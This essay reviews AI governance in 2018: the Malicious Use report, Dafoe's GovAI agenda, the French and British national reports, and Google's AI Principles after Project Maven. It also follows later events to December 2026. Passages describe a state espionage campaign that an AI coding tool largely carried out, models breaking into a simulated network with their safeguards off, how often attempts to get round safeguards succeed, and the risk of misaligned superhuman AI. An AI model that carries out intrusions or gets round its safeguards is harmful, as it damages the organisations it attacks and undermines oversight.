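# AI governance in 2018: national strategies, Google's AI Principles and the EU expert group

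## AI at the start of 2018, and what researchers warned of

AI governance consists of the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. In 2018, national governments, the G7, the European Commission, the US Congress and Google produced early policies for AI. Researchers at Oxford led work on two documents about the risks such policies might have to guard against.

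AI systems at the start of 2018 were narrow, meaning that each did one kind of task, but they had improved quickly. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) noted in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the best image recognition systems had gone from about 70% to 98% correct in roughly five years, on a standard test where people score 95%. Some programs beat the top players at chess and Go, and others could generate faces that looked nearly like photographs. Much of robotics had progressed far less, and AI systems still did poorly at anything that required common sense.

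The AI policies of 2018 varied in how binding they were, and most were national strategies or voluntary principles. A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for promoting and steering AI, with or without funding. Voluntary principles are commitments that a company, expert group or government states for itself and that no court enforces. Binding law is a set of rules that a regulator or court can enforce with penalties.

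### The Malicious Use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out in February 2018. Its 26 authors worked at Oxford, Cambridge and other universities, at the laboratory OpenAI, at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and at several think tanks and companies. They wrote up and expanded on a workshop held in Oxford a year earlier. A House of Lords committee drew on the paper that spring.

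*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* defined malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It covered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. It left out accidents, which it assigned to the separate field of AI safety, and indirect effects such as mass unemployment. It also left out the danger that competing developers would cut corners on safety, though it called threats of that sort real and urgent.

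*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* listed properties of AI that matter for security and examined their consequences, rather than guessing at particular attacks. AI is dual-use, meaning that the same system can serve helpful or harmful ends, civilian or military. A program that searches software for flaws, for example, is useful to both attackers and defenders. AI systems are often efficient, because a trained system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable, because more computing power or more copies will do more of the task. A face recognition system can watch many camera feeds for much less than the cost of human analysts. AI systems can also exceed human performance. They let people act from a distance, where they are less likely to be discovered and see less of their victims. New methods spread quickly, and researchers often reproduced a new algorithm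 within days or weeks. AI systems also had weaknesses that differed from those of ordinary software and that nobody yet knew how to remove.

The researchers expected three changes to follow from these properties. Existing threats would expand, because cheap systems that spread easily would put attacks within reach of more people, scalable ones would let each attacker do more, and more targets would become worth attacking. New threats would appear, both because AI could do things that no person can, such as convincingly imitate a stranger's voice, and because defenders who adopted AI would take on its weaknesses. The typical attack would also become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

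Email fraud illustrates this reasoning. A fraudster can profit from sending one crude message to millions of people, even though nearly all of them ignore it, because sending it costs almost nothing. A message tailored to one person works far more often but takes skilled labour, so it is profitable only if the target is rich or important. An attempt is worth making when the chance of success times the takings exceeds the cost. Suppose a tailored message succeeds one time in ten and costs $100 of labour. The fraudster must then be able to take more than $1,000 from the victim. If software cuts the cost to $1, the threshold falls to $10, and the fraudster can profitably send tailored messages to almost everyone.

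The argument applies to most attacks whose main cost is skilled labour. It also applies to defence, since spam filters are cheap to copy too. Brundage and colleagues declined to say whether attackers or defenders would win in the long run, but they expected it to be much harder to protect people from manipulation than computers from intrusion.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* sorted the threats into three domains. Digital security covers attacks on computers and fraud against their users. Physical security covers attacks with drones and other machines. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and forged video. In this last domain, the researchers worried most about authoritarian states, but also about whether democracies could sustain truthful public debate.

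Their four recommendations were mild by comparison. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm. The field should borrow practices from areas with longer experience, such as computer security, where organisations employ people to attack their own systems. More kinds of people, from ethicists to the general public, should join the discussion. The first two recommendations responded to a worry raised at the workshop that officials who did not understand AI might write bad rules, and that researchers who feared bad rules might avoid the subject, leaving the officials no better informed.

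The proposals on openness would require more of researchers. In 2018, machine learning researchers generally published their work freely, often with the source code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a result, and suggested mechanisms to investigate. One was to assess the risks of a result before publishing it. Another was to offer access through a central provider, so that customers could use a system over the internet, under terms and limits, without holding its code. A third was to share hazardous results only among organisations that met agreed security standards.

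They also made the case for openness. Free publication lets researchers build on one another's work and turns theory into useful products sooner. Withholding results shuts out well-meaning researchers, including those who look for flaws to fix, and it cannot fully succeed, because a determined and well-funded adversary can steal unpublished work. Companies might also cite safety when their motive was commercial, so the authors wanted anyone who withheld results to explain why in public. Central access concentrates power in the provider, a concentration that some people at the workshop thought was the biggest threat of all.

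### How the forecasts fared

A year later, OpenAI, where three of the 26 authors worked, became the first prominent lab to try such restraint. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text-generating system, but released only a small version, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. Critics objected that other researchers could not check the work and that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, perhaps for publicity. Defenders replied that the field needed practice before a truly dangerous model arrived. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own replication of the full-size model, so the claim that methods spread quickly held up well. OpenAI reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, but it is impossible to tell whether the delay prevented any harm, because there might have been none anyway.

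Stronger evidence about the threats themselves came later. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool for espionage against roughly 30 targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. According to the State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*, the model carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, at a speed no human team could match. Only some of the intrusions succeeded, and the model's fabrications limited the damage. This fits the prediction that attackers would do more with the same staff. It is weak evidence on whether AI brings in new attackers, since a state-backed group already had money and skill. It counts somewhat against the prediction that attacks would be hard to trace, because the company that ran the model named a culprit. The State of AI Report also puts corporate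 losses in some cases of fraud with forged video or audio at eight figures, which is close to what researchers had feared from impersonation.

Results from December 2026 bear on how far the automation can go. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The network had passed a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about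 $50 of computing. That speed and low cost are an example of what Brundage and colleagues called efficiency.

The test had limits. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and, according to Thesis9, a setup error gave the model a head start. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular found that the earlier of the two models could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Still, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

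By then two of the ideas on openness had become ordinary practice at OpenAI. The company assesses models against a written scale of cyber risk, and before Astra's release it stated that it could not rule out the top level, "Critical". Customers reach the model through OpenAI's own service, which applies stricter limits to accounts it judges higher-risk. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still got through.

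The clearest case of withholding came on 5 December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods. They described no immediate threat to the public, and they are moving their own systems to newer standards, which do not share the weaknesses, by the middle of 2027. Brundage and colleagues had proposed something close to this, modelled on the practice in computer security of telling the people who can repair a flaw before telling the world. The labs also gave their reasons in public, as Brundage and colleagues had asked. But outsiders cannot weigh those reasons properly while the findings stay secret, so few people outside the companies and the government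 can judge whether the danger is too small to justify secrecy, as critics said of GPT-2.

### Dafoe's research agenda

Corner-cutting among competitors, which *Malicious Use* had set aside, is one of the main concerns of *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018). Allan Dafoe studied international politics at Oxford and co-wrote *Malicious Use* with 25 others. He drafted *AI Governance*, a research agenda, in July 2017 and published it in August 2018 as director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The field was tiny, and Dafoe counted five full-time researchers in his core team in the *GovAI Annual Report 2018*.

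He separated AI safety, the technical question of how to build AI, from AI governance, which concerns the institutions and settings in which people build and use it. By "advanced AI" he meant systems substantially more capable than those of 2018. His questions fall into three clusters, which he explained by comparing the work to building a city. The technical landscape covers what AI will be able to do, how soon, and how hard it will be to make safe, much as a builder needs to know the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers how firms, governments, researchers and publics will pursue their interests, as developers and residents do in a city. Ideal governance covers what all of them would build if they could cooperate, which corresponds to the city's master plan.

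Dafoe named four sources of catastrophic risk. Surveillance, manipulation and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow. AI could lead to war between great powers, even nuclear war, by tempting one of them to strike first or by speeding up a crisis beyond human control. Developers could build broadly superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values, with extinction as the worst outcome. Competition could also push everyone to gradually give up what they care about in order to keep up. He treated all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and concluded that the right institutions could greatly reduce them.

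Race dynamics make several of these worse. Dafoe defined a technology race by the large gain from being ahead of the others. Because caution takes time and can let rivals get ahead, each competitor takes less care than is wise, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Dafoe found it plausible that the danger is greatest when the race is close, since a developer with a long lead has time to pause. But he wanted this tested, and pointed to an economic model in which the race is most intense when the rivals are far apart. If close races are the most dangerous, leaders should arguably stop their results from spreading, which would be a reason for secrecy separate from malicious use.

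In May 2018 Dafoe said in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that newspapers and security thinkers had seized on Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin had made it, apparently off the cuff, while talking to Russian students about their science projects. Belief in such a remark can be enough to start a race, because a rival who takes it seriously must prepare, and others must then prepare for the rival. Similar reasoning appeared in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI defended their cryptography research partly on the ground that American labs are not the only ones, and that holding back would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They may well be right, but this kind of reasoning also keeps a race going.

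As a way out, Dafoe sketched four models of an international agency, each stronger than the last:

- an agency that sets safety standards, which he thought almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing;
- one that also checks compliance and authorises states to impose sanctions, like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- one with the means to enforce the rules itself;
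- one that controls the dangerous technology directly and holds a monopoly on it, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

Dafoe conjectured that states are likelier to cooperate under six conditions, and thought AI did comparatively well on two. One is that the parties see a strong common interest in a deal, which he expected only if they came to regard unrestricted racing as a threat to their existence. The UN Security Council held a high-level debate on AI in September 2025, but it was a scheduled session, and the State of AI Report found no emergency session on an AI attack since. States seem interested in the issue, but much less alarmed than Dafoe had in mind.

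The other is trust, about which Dafoe was hopeful because China and the West got on relatively well compared with the parties to other arms races. This judgement has held up worst. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Three years later, the American company Anthropic disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its model to spy on some 30 organisations. Both grievances remained unresolved at the start of 2026.

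He already thought AI did badly on the remaining four conditions, which are that the parties agree on what counts as compliance and can verify it easily, publicly and quickly. He told Wiblin and Harris that compliance is easier to define and verify for nuclear technology, because some steps in the fuel cycle make sense only for a country that wants a bomb, whereas a capable AI system can move from a harmless task to a dangerous one. The British tests of 2026 show that a government body can measure a model's abilities in some detail. But testing a model with its safeguards off requires the developer's cooperation, which a rival state could not count on.

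A state should also lose little if the other side cheats, and gain little by cheating itself. Dafoe thought the risk would be lower if near-term AI were predictably unremarkable, but it has not been. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended network, and by December two models had completed a much harder one. A government that secretly knew of that month's cryptographic weaknesses would have had an obvious reason not to disclose them. Of the six conditions, only a common interest can fairly be said to have strengthened since 2018.

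### Forecasts, and the case against extreme risks

How much any of this matters depends on when advanced AI arrives. Dafoe wrote that AI experts put the chance of AI that would transform wealth, welfare or power on the scale of the nuclear or even the industrial revolution at about 10% within a decade and about 25% within two. The figures are the median respondent's answers in a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace led and Dafoe co-wrote, but they refer to a more demanding milestone, when AI will be better than all humans at all tasks. AI could transform a great deal before then, so the figures probably understate the chance of the transformation Dafoe described.

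Dafoe warned against relying on these forecasts, because nobody had shown that the respondents' probabilities were well calibrated, and they were not experts in forecasting or in the broad course of AI. He added informally that more careful methods gave a similar answer. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in late 2023, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than the 50% date from a year before. Those researchers answered before the models of 2026 existed. Dafoe's own first decade runs until August 2028.

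An obvious objection to building a field on such numbers is that biased algorithms, intrusive surveillance and automation already harm people, and work on hypothetical superhuman systems takes time away from those problems. Dafoe gave several reasons for focusing on extreme risks. He argued that they often need attention earlier and that markets are less likely to deal with them. Many people also mind losses more than they value gains, so preventing harm does a lot for welfare. And he was writing for scholars, officials and philanthropists who already put extreme stakes first, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where effort does the most good. He added that he was not necessarily claiming that extreme risks were probable or that they were the most important ones.

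The point about markets is the strongest of these, though it also applies to many present harms, since companies have little financial incentive to refrain from surveillance. The point about his readers explains the agenda but doesn't justify it. He gave a better reply in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, where he argued that even if AI research stopped that day, the technology of 2018 with more data, sensors and computing power could bring mass unemployment, global monopolies, pervasive surveillance and a less stable nuclear balance. On surveillance and jobs, at least, people worried about the present and people worried about catastrophe would want much of the same work done. They differ over harms that stay small and local, such as an unfair loan decision, which the agenda does little to address.

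## The national strategies, and the French and British reports of spring 2018

While Dafoe was drafting his research agenda, governments were publishing plans that treated AI mainly as a source of economic growth. Canada's came first, in March 2017, and provided C$125 million over five years for researchers and for three institutes, in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal. It contained almost nothing on particular industries, data or retraining. China's plan, published in July 2017, set targets but no budget. China was to match its competitors in AI by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan. The Chinese government also aimed to lead in laws and ethical norms for AI.

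Dutton first published *An Overview of National AI Strategies* (2018), a running list, in June 2018, and it had 17 entries by late July. In December, his survey for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), listed 18. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because there was no agreed definition of a strategy. In the summer Dutton wrote that Australia did not yet have a strategy and had only set aside AU$29.9 million in its budget, but in December he counted it among the countries with a funded strategy.

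His summer survey compared the plans' coverage of research, talent, skills, adoption by business and government, ethics, regulation, and data. In December he separated nine funded plans with specific policies from nine "guiding documents", which set out aims for later policy. The table compares five governments.

| Government | Date | Main emphasis | Money announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | March 2017 | Research and talent | C$125 million over five years |
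| China | July 2017 | All areas | None in the plan itself |
| France | March 2018 | Nearly all areas, with research first | €1.5 billion by 2022 |
| India | June 2018 | Research, skills, and adoption in fields such as health and farming | None; more than 30 recommendations |
| Germany | July 2018 (aims), November 2018 (strategy) | Research and its transfer to business | None in July; about €3 billion by 2025 in November |

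China's strategy had no budget, but the country soon announced an AI business park worth about $2 billion, more than France had promised for its whole strategy. The strategies that did have funding ranged from under $25 million in Australia to nearly $2 billion in South Korea. The United States had no coordinated strategy, though its military paid for a great deal of AI research.

Dutton found that industrial use was the top priority in eight of the 18 strategies and research in seven. Inclusion ranked last and the future of work second to last. The French report of March 2018 gave both an unusual amount of space.

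### The Villani report

Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of the French parliament, led a six-month inquiry for the prime minister and published the results on 29 March 2018. In *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, Villani (2018) argued that France and Europe were becoming "digital colonies" of American and Chinese companies. Machine learning systems learn from examples, so companies with a lot of data have an advantage, and a few platforms held most of the data. American platforms captured almost 80% of visits to the 25 most popular websites in France. Russia and China kept most of their own users' data, which Villani credited largely to governments that had deliberately built up national companies. The French state also depended on foreign suppliers. For example, its domestic intelligence service used software from Palantir, an American company with links to the CIA.

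Villani thought the platforms had already won the contest for personal data, but that Europe could still compete for data from particular sectors, such as hospital records or traffic measurements. He argued that data becomes more valuable when combined, and that the organisation that collects it is often not the one best placed to use it. Yet around 90% of the businesses in a 2017 survey shared no data with other businesses. Villani wanted companies and public bodies to pool their sectoral data, with the state as a trusted intermediary. He also wanted the state to be able to force the release of some private data in the public interest.

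He also saw the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law about to take effect, as a competitive advantage. He wrote that if it had existed 20 years earlier, Google, Facebook and Amazon would probably have found it harder to enter the European market. This is speculative, since the same rules would also have burdened young European companies.

Industrial policy would focus on health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. France had strengths in these sectors, the public had a clear interest in them, and little would happen there without the state. Companies in these sectors would get shared data platforms and temporary relief from some rules while they tested products. The state could also use its purchasing, worth nearly €70 billion a year, to support European suppliers.

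To keep researchers from leaving for foreign companies, Villani proposed a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes with little paperwork, a supercomputer for AI research, and starting salaries at least twice as high. He also wanted to triple the number of people trained in AI within three years.

Villani pointed out a flaw in how France pays for retraining. Employers contribute in proportion to their payroll. A company that writes software for self-driving cars may take a large share of the profits with few employees, so it would pay little towards retraining the people at other firms whose jobs it changes. Villani proposed negotiations over how to share the gains along the whole chain of production, and a public laboratory that would forecast changes in work and test retraining schemes on the groups most at risk. He didn't say what should happen if the companies refused to share.

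His ecological proposals covered both how AI could help the environment and how it harms it. He called for public data on weather, energy and farming to be opened by 2019, for more efficient chips, and for a calculator that people could use to compare the footprints of digital products. For inclusion, he set a target of 40% women among students of digital subjects by 2020 and proposed help for people who struggle with official paperwork.

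The proposal on auditing algorithms was the most concrete part of Villani's chapter on ethics. A neural network's decisions are often impossible to explain in plain terms, and companies guard their code as a trade secret. Villani argued that auditors often don't need the code. To check a recruitment website for sex discrimination, they could submit many invented CVs from men and women with the same careers, then compare the interviews and salaries offered. The state would certify a body of experts to run such tests for courts, regulators and the Defender of Rights, France's ombudsman, and could oblige companies to open their systems to these experts. This method can show that a system treats two groups differently even when nobody can explain why. It works less well when auditors cannot invent realistic cases or do not know which groups to compare.

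### What France adopted and what it spent

President Emmanuel Macron announced the French strategy on the day the report came out. He promised €1.5 billion of public money over his five-year term, a network of four or five institutes, more open public data and rules to make algorithms transparent and fair. He adopted much of Villani's programme but scaled it back. For example, the government planned to double the number of students trained in AI, where Villani had wanted to triple it. Dutton noted that Macron's speech mentioned only health and transport as priority sectors, though the environment and security were back among the priorities by November.

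That month the government presented a research plan under which the state would spend €665 million by 2022. This was the research portion of the €1.5 billion, although Campus France's *Artificial intelligence* announced it as the sum France would spend on its "national plan". According to the research ministry's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), partners such as companies, universities and the European Commission were to raise the total to €1,023 million. The institutes would receive the largest share of the state's money, €200 million, and computing would get €115 million.

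The Cour des comptes, France's public auditor, found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the state had planned €1,527 million for 2018 to 2022 and committed €1,272 million, or 83%.

| Purpose | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
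| Higher education below doctoral level | 128 | 0 |

These figures are approximate, because the ministries had not tracked their spending properly and struggled to reconstruct it. The auditors also categorised it differently from the 2018 plan, counting some innovation projects under the economy instead of research. Still, research got more than planned while support for companies fell by more than two thirds, a shift too large to be explained by bookkeeping alone.

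The research money helped open four institutes with 150 research chairs between them, which brought together more than 500 researchers over four years. The Jean Zay supercomputer began operating near Paris in 2019. It ran at 16 petaflops (16 million billion operations a second), compared with 200 for Summit, one of the best American machines. The government expanded it three times, but demand always exceeded its capacity. Researchers on the BigScience project built a language model, Bloom, that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3, but nobody assembled the companies and money to turn it into a product like ChatGPT. France also attracted fewer researchers from abroad than it had hoped.

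The auditors judged that about a third of Villani's recommendations remained largely undone in 2025. A second phase, for 2023 to 2025, had a budget of €1.1 billion, a third less than the government had first announced, and the state had used only 35% of it by June 2025. In February 2025 the government stated in *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, 2025) that more than €2.5 billion had gone into research and technology since 2018. The auditors' figures come to about €2.4 billion counting the whole second budget, or roughly €1.7 billion counting only what the state had used. The government may have included money that the auditors left out, but its figure looks generous.

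### The Lords report

On 16 April 2018, less than three weeks after the Villani report, a House of Lords select committee published *AI in the UK*. The committee was less interested than Villani in competing with the United States and China. Given how much those countries were investing, it called vague talk of Britain "leading" in AI unrealistic and unhelpful. It was impressed by countries that had picked a role, such as Canada, which was trying to bring researchers home, and Germany, which was focusing on manufacturing. It suggested that Britain's role could be ethics, because the country had strong universities, law firms and public institutions.

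The committee also thought that many hopes and fears about AI were out of proportion. It had discussed superintelligent machines, but concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Its main concerns were prejudice in automated decisions, the power of companies that hold huge amounts of data, lost jobs, and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. It warned that regulators might have to ban opaque systems from sensitive uses if companies didn't make them easier to understand.

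The committee's witnesses disagreed about regulation, and few could say which rules they wanted. Some, including the industry body techUK and the Law Society, thought existing law was enough, at least for now. Others wanted to proceed in stages because they feared that bad rules would stifle innovation or be outdated by the time they took effect. A third group wanted immediate action. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics argued that delay would perpetuate injustice, and the law firm Bristows pointed out that strict rules had helped people trust aviation.

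The committee decided that AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage" and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. It had heard several reasons for this:

- AI is part of many different products, so no single set of rules would fit them all.
- Product liability and consumer law already covered many of the possible harms, and the GDPR would strengthen the rules on personal data.
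- Companies could escape a law on "AI" by calling their software something else.
- A new AI regulator would overlap with many others.

The point about labels is weaker than it looks, because a law can define systems by what they do, whatever their makers call them. The argument for relying on existing regulators depends on whether they have enough staff and the right powers. The committee recognised this. It asked for a review of the regulators' resources and wanted the government's new Office for AI to look for gaps between them.

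In place of a law, the House of Lords committee proposed a voluntary code based on five principles:

1. AI should serve the common good.
2. It should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use it to weaken people's privacy or their rights over data.
4. Everyone should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside it.
5. No AI system should ever have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

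An outside body, perhaps the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, would check whether the organisations that signed were keeping to the code, and could withdraw its seal of approval if they weren't. The committee had reason to want such a check, because an executive at the chip company Nvidia had struggled to answer when asked how the firm made sure that employees followed its ethical principles. The software entrepreneur Mike Lynch told the committee that only law would work, since people did not agree on what was acceptable. The committee suggested that the code could later become the basis for legislation.

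The committee's last major proposal was a global summit in London by the end of 2019, where governments, companies, academics and civil society would agree on a common ethical framework. Researchers at Cambridge had warned the committee of an AI "arms race" in which countries neglected safety, and it wanted Britain to steer the world away from one.

### The Bletchley summit and the case for a law

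The British government replied in June 2018 and agreed that a general AI law would be inappropriate. Its March 2023 white paper took the same approach, proposing five principles that existing regulators would apply without any new legal duty.

The summit that the Lords committee had proposed did not take place in London by the end of 2019. Britain held one at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. The Lords had wanted a framework for the ethical use of AI in general, with everyone on as equal a footing as possible, but the governments at Bletchley concentrated on the most capable models and acknowledged that these could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and rights groups, complained in an open letter that the summit had shut out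 the people AI was already affecting.

Britain used the occasion to launch the body now called the AI Security Institute, whose tests have since shown that AI models can break into a simulated company network without human help. Such attacks are hardly mundane, but they don't require superintelligence. The committee cited the Malicious Use report and asked the government to study AI in cybersecurity, but its summary played down the most serious risks more than later evidence justifies. Its concerns about bias, jobs and concentrated power were better founded, and these remain problems whatever happens with more advanced systems.

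One of the committee's members, Lord Holmes of Richmond, has become a leading advocate of the AI law that the committee declined to recommend. He introduced a bill in November 2023, which passed the Lords but fell when parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. He introduced it again in March 2025 and was still arguing for a law in 2026. The bill would create an AI Authority to find gaps between regulators and make sure that each of them deals with AI. Because the Authority would not replace those regulators, the bill is closer to the committee's reasoning than it first appears, but it differs in making the search for gaps a legal duty.

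Holmes argues that voluntary principles give people little help when a system harms them. For example, a job applicant rejected by a program may have no obvious regulator to turn to. Opponents can still reply that AI changes too fast for legislation and that new duties would deter investors. The committee also observed that few people could say what a law should contain, but that objection is much weaker now because Holmes has written one and the EU adopted a much longer one in 2024.

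### Whether the plans fed a race

Critics can complain that the strategies of 2017 and 2018 encouraged a race and promised more than they paid for. How people wrote about the strategies is evidence for the first complaint. Dutton opened his survey by saying that the race to lead in AI had "officially begun". Villani and the Lords both quoted Putin's remark about ruling the world, although the Lords added that he had also promised to share Russia's knowledge. Dafoe argued that belief in a race can be enough to start one.

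The public money in the national strategies can't have sped up the leading companies much. Nvidia told the House of Lords committee that Baidu and Google were investing an estimated $20–30 billion in AI research. France had promised €1.5 billion over five years. If the strategies contributed to a race, they did so mostly by persuading governments that they were competing in one.

The complaint about funding is easier to prove. Half of the 18 strategies had no funding when governments announced them, and France fell short of its plan even though it had funding. The gap between announcements and results is still a political issue there. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the government, Valentin contrasted €109 billion of AI announcements with the auditors' findings.

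Defenders of the strategies can argue that governments put money where it could make a difference. No ministry could create a European Google, but it could pay for laboratories, computers and doctoral students, and give researchers a reason to stay. The Cour des comptes concluded that the priority given to research had kept France from falling behind, which lends this argument some support. However, its auditors could not observe what would have happened without that priority, and private investment also contributed to France's recent rise in international rankings. Nor does this argument account for the government's failure to spend any of the €128 million it had planned for training students below doctoral level, which was as much within its power as paying for laboratories.

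## Google's AI Principles and the US security commission, March to August 2018

The national strategies were mostly plans for promoting AI. In the same months, a dispute over a military contract led Google to publish a list of things it would not do with AI, and Congress created a commission to advise on AI and national security.

### The Project Maven dispute

By 2017 drones were recording far more video than the US military's analysts could watch. In April of that year Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven to deal with this. Its software flagged objects in the footage, such as vehicles and people, for an analyst.

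Gizmodo revealed on 6 March 2018 that Google was working on the project. Google replied that it was supplying open-source software, that people would review whatever the system flagged, and that the uses were non-offensive. Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud business, defended the contract at a staff meeting. But the New York Times reported that the Pentagon could use such software to improve the targeting of drone strikes. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* reproduces the passage.

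On 4 April the Times published a protest letter signed by more than 3,000 Google employees, a number that later passed 4,000. The employees wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*. They asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel Maven and to enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. By mid-May about a dozen employees had resigned. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019, and Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June.

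The military has to find a target before it can strike it, so software that finds targets faster contributes to the strike even if a person gives the order. The protesters therefore did not have to show that Maven would kill anyone by itself. The employees argued that they could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for their work to a customer. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2018), outside researchers warned of an alliance between companies that hold personal data on people everywhere and the military of one country.

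Work, who had left office by then, replied that the employees were thinking about the lives the software might take rather than those it might save, for example by spotting an attack on soldiers or civilians in time. He also objected to Google's new AI centre in Beijing, whose results he expected to reach the Chinese military. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, similarly criticised companies that wanted Chinese business but refused to work with the American armed forces. Democratic accountability also supports their position, since voters can remove a government whose wars they dislike but have no say over Google's staff. If good engineers refuse to help a military, it will probably still fight, but with worse software.

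Later events supported both sides. Maven continued after Google withdrew because other companies took over the work. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US military had used Maven's software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, a use the protesters had feared.

### What the principles said

Google called its principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It set seven objectives: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit the other principles. Google would judge a use by its main purpose, its scale, whether others could supply the same technology, and whether Google was selling a general tool or building something for one customer.

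Google then listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks);
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms";
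- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with broadly recognised human rights or international law.

Google expressly kept its other military work, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and said it would look for more.

On the day the principles were published, Kelleher (2018) pointed out in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* how much their qualifiers left open. The weapons clause does not cover a tool with many uses unless injury is the main one. Google weighs the benefits and harms itself and does not say how. No treaty sets out the accepted norms of surveillance, and most governments spy. Google had a reasonable excuse for some of this vagueness. It sells general-purpose software and cannot control everything that customers do with it, and a ban on anything that might help to injure someone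 would cover maps and email.

The wording of the principles left room for argument over Maven. Software that labels vehicles in a video is not itself a weapon, and Google could have argued that its principal purpose was to save analysts' time. An opponent could have cited the word "implementation" and argued that the software would directly facilitate injury if commanders mostly used the labels to choose whom to strike. Settling that would require facts about military operations that the Pentagon keeps secret. Under the clause on overall harm, Google would have had to weigh deaths from strikes against lives saved, with no agreed way to estimate either. The surveillance clause would probably not have applied, because armies have always watched their enemies in war. The clause on international law would have mattered only to someone who thought the strikes were unlawful, as some lawyers did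 where the United States was not formally at war.

Google could therefore have kept working on Maven without clearly violating the text of its principles. But a spokesperson told The Verge that the company would not have taken the project if the principles had existed earlier. Google was interpreting them more strictly than the wording required, and it could later interpret them more loosely.

### How Google applied them

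In its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update*, Google described three levels of review. A "responsible innovation" team, which included ethicists and human rights specialists, handled daily assessments. A group of senior experts advised on particular cases and could decide on launches, and top executives handled the hardest cases. Google had reviewed hundreds of projects in a year. In one case, researchers had written a paper on a system that could learn to imitate a voice from little data. Google let them publish it because the system needed better recordings than an impostor could usually find online, and listeners could still tell real speech from fake. But it withheld the models and the code for training them on arbitrary recordings, which is close to what the Malicious Use report had recommended in February 2018. None of the three cases Google described was military, so outsiders could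 not see how it applied the weapons clause.

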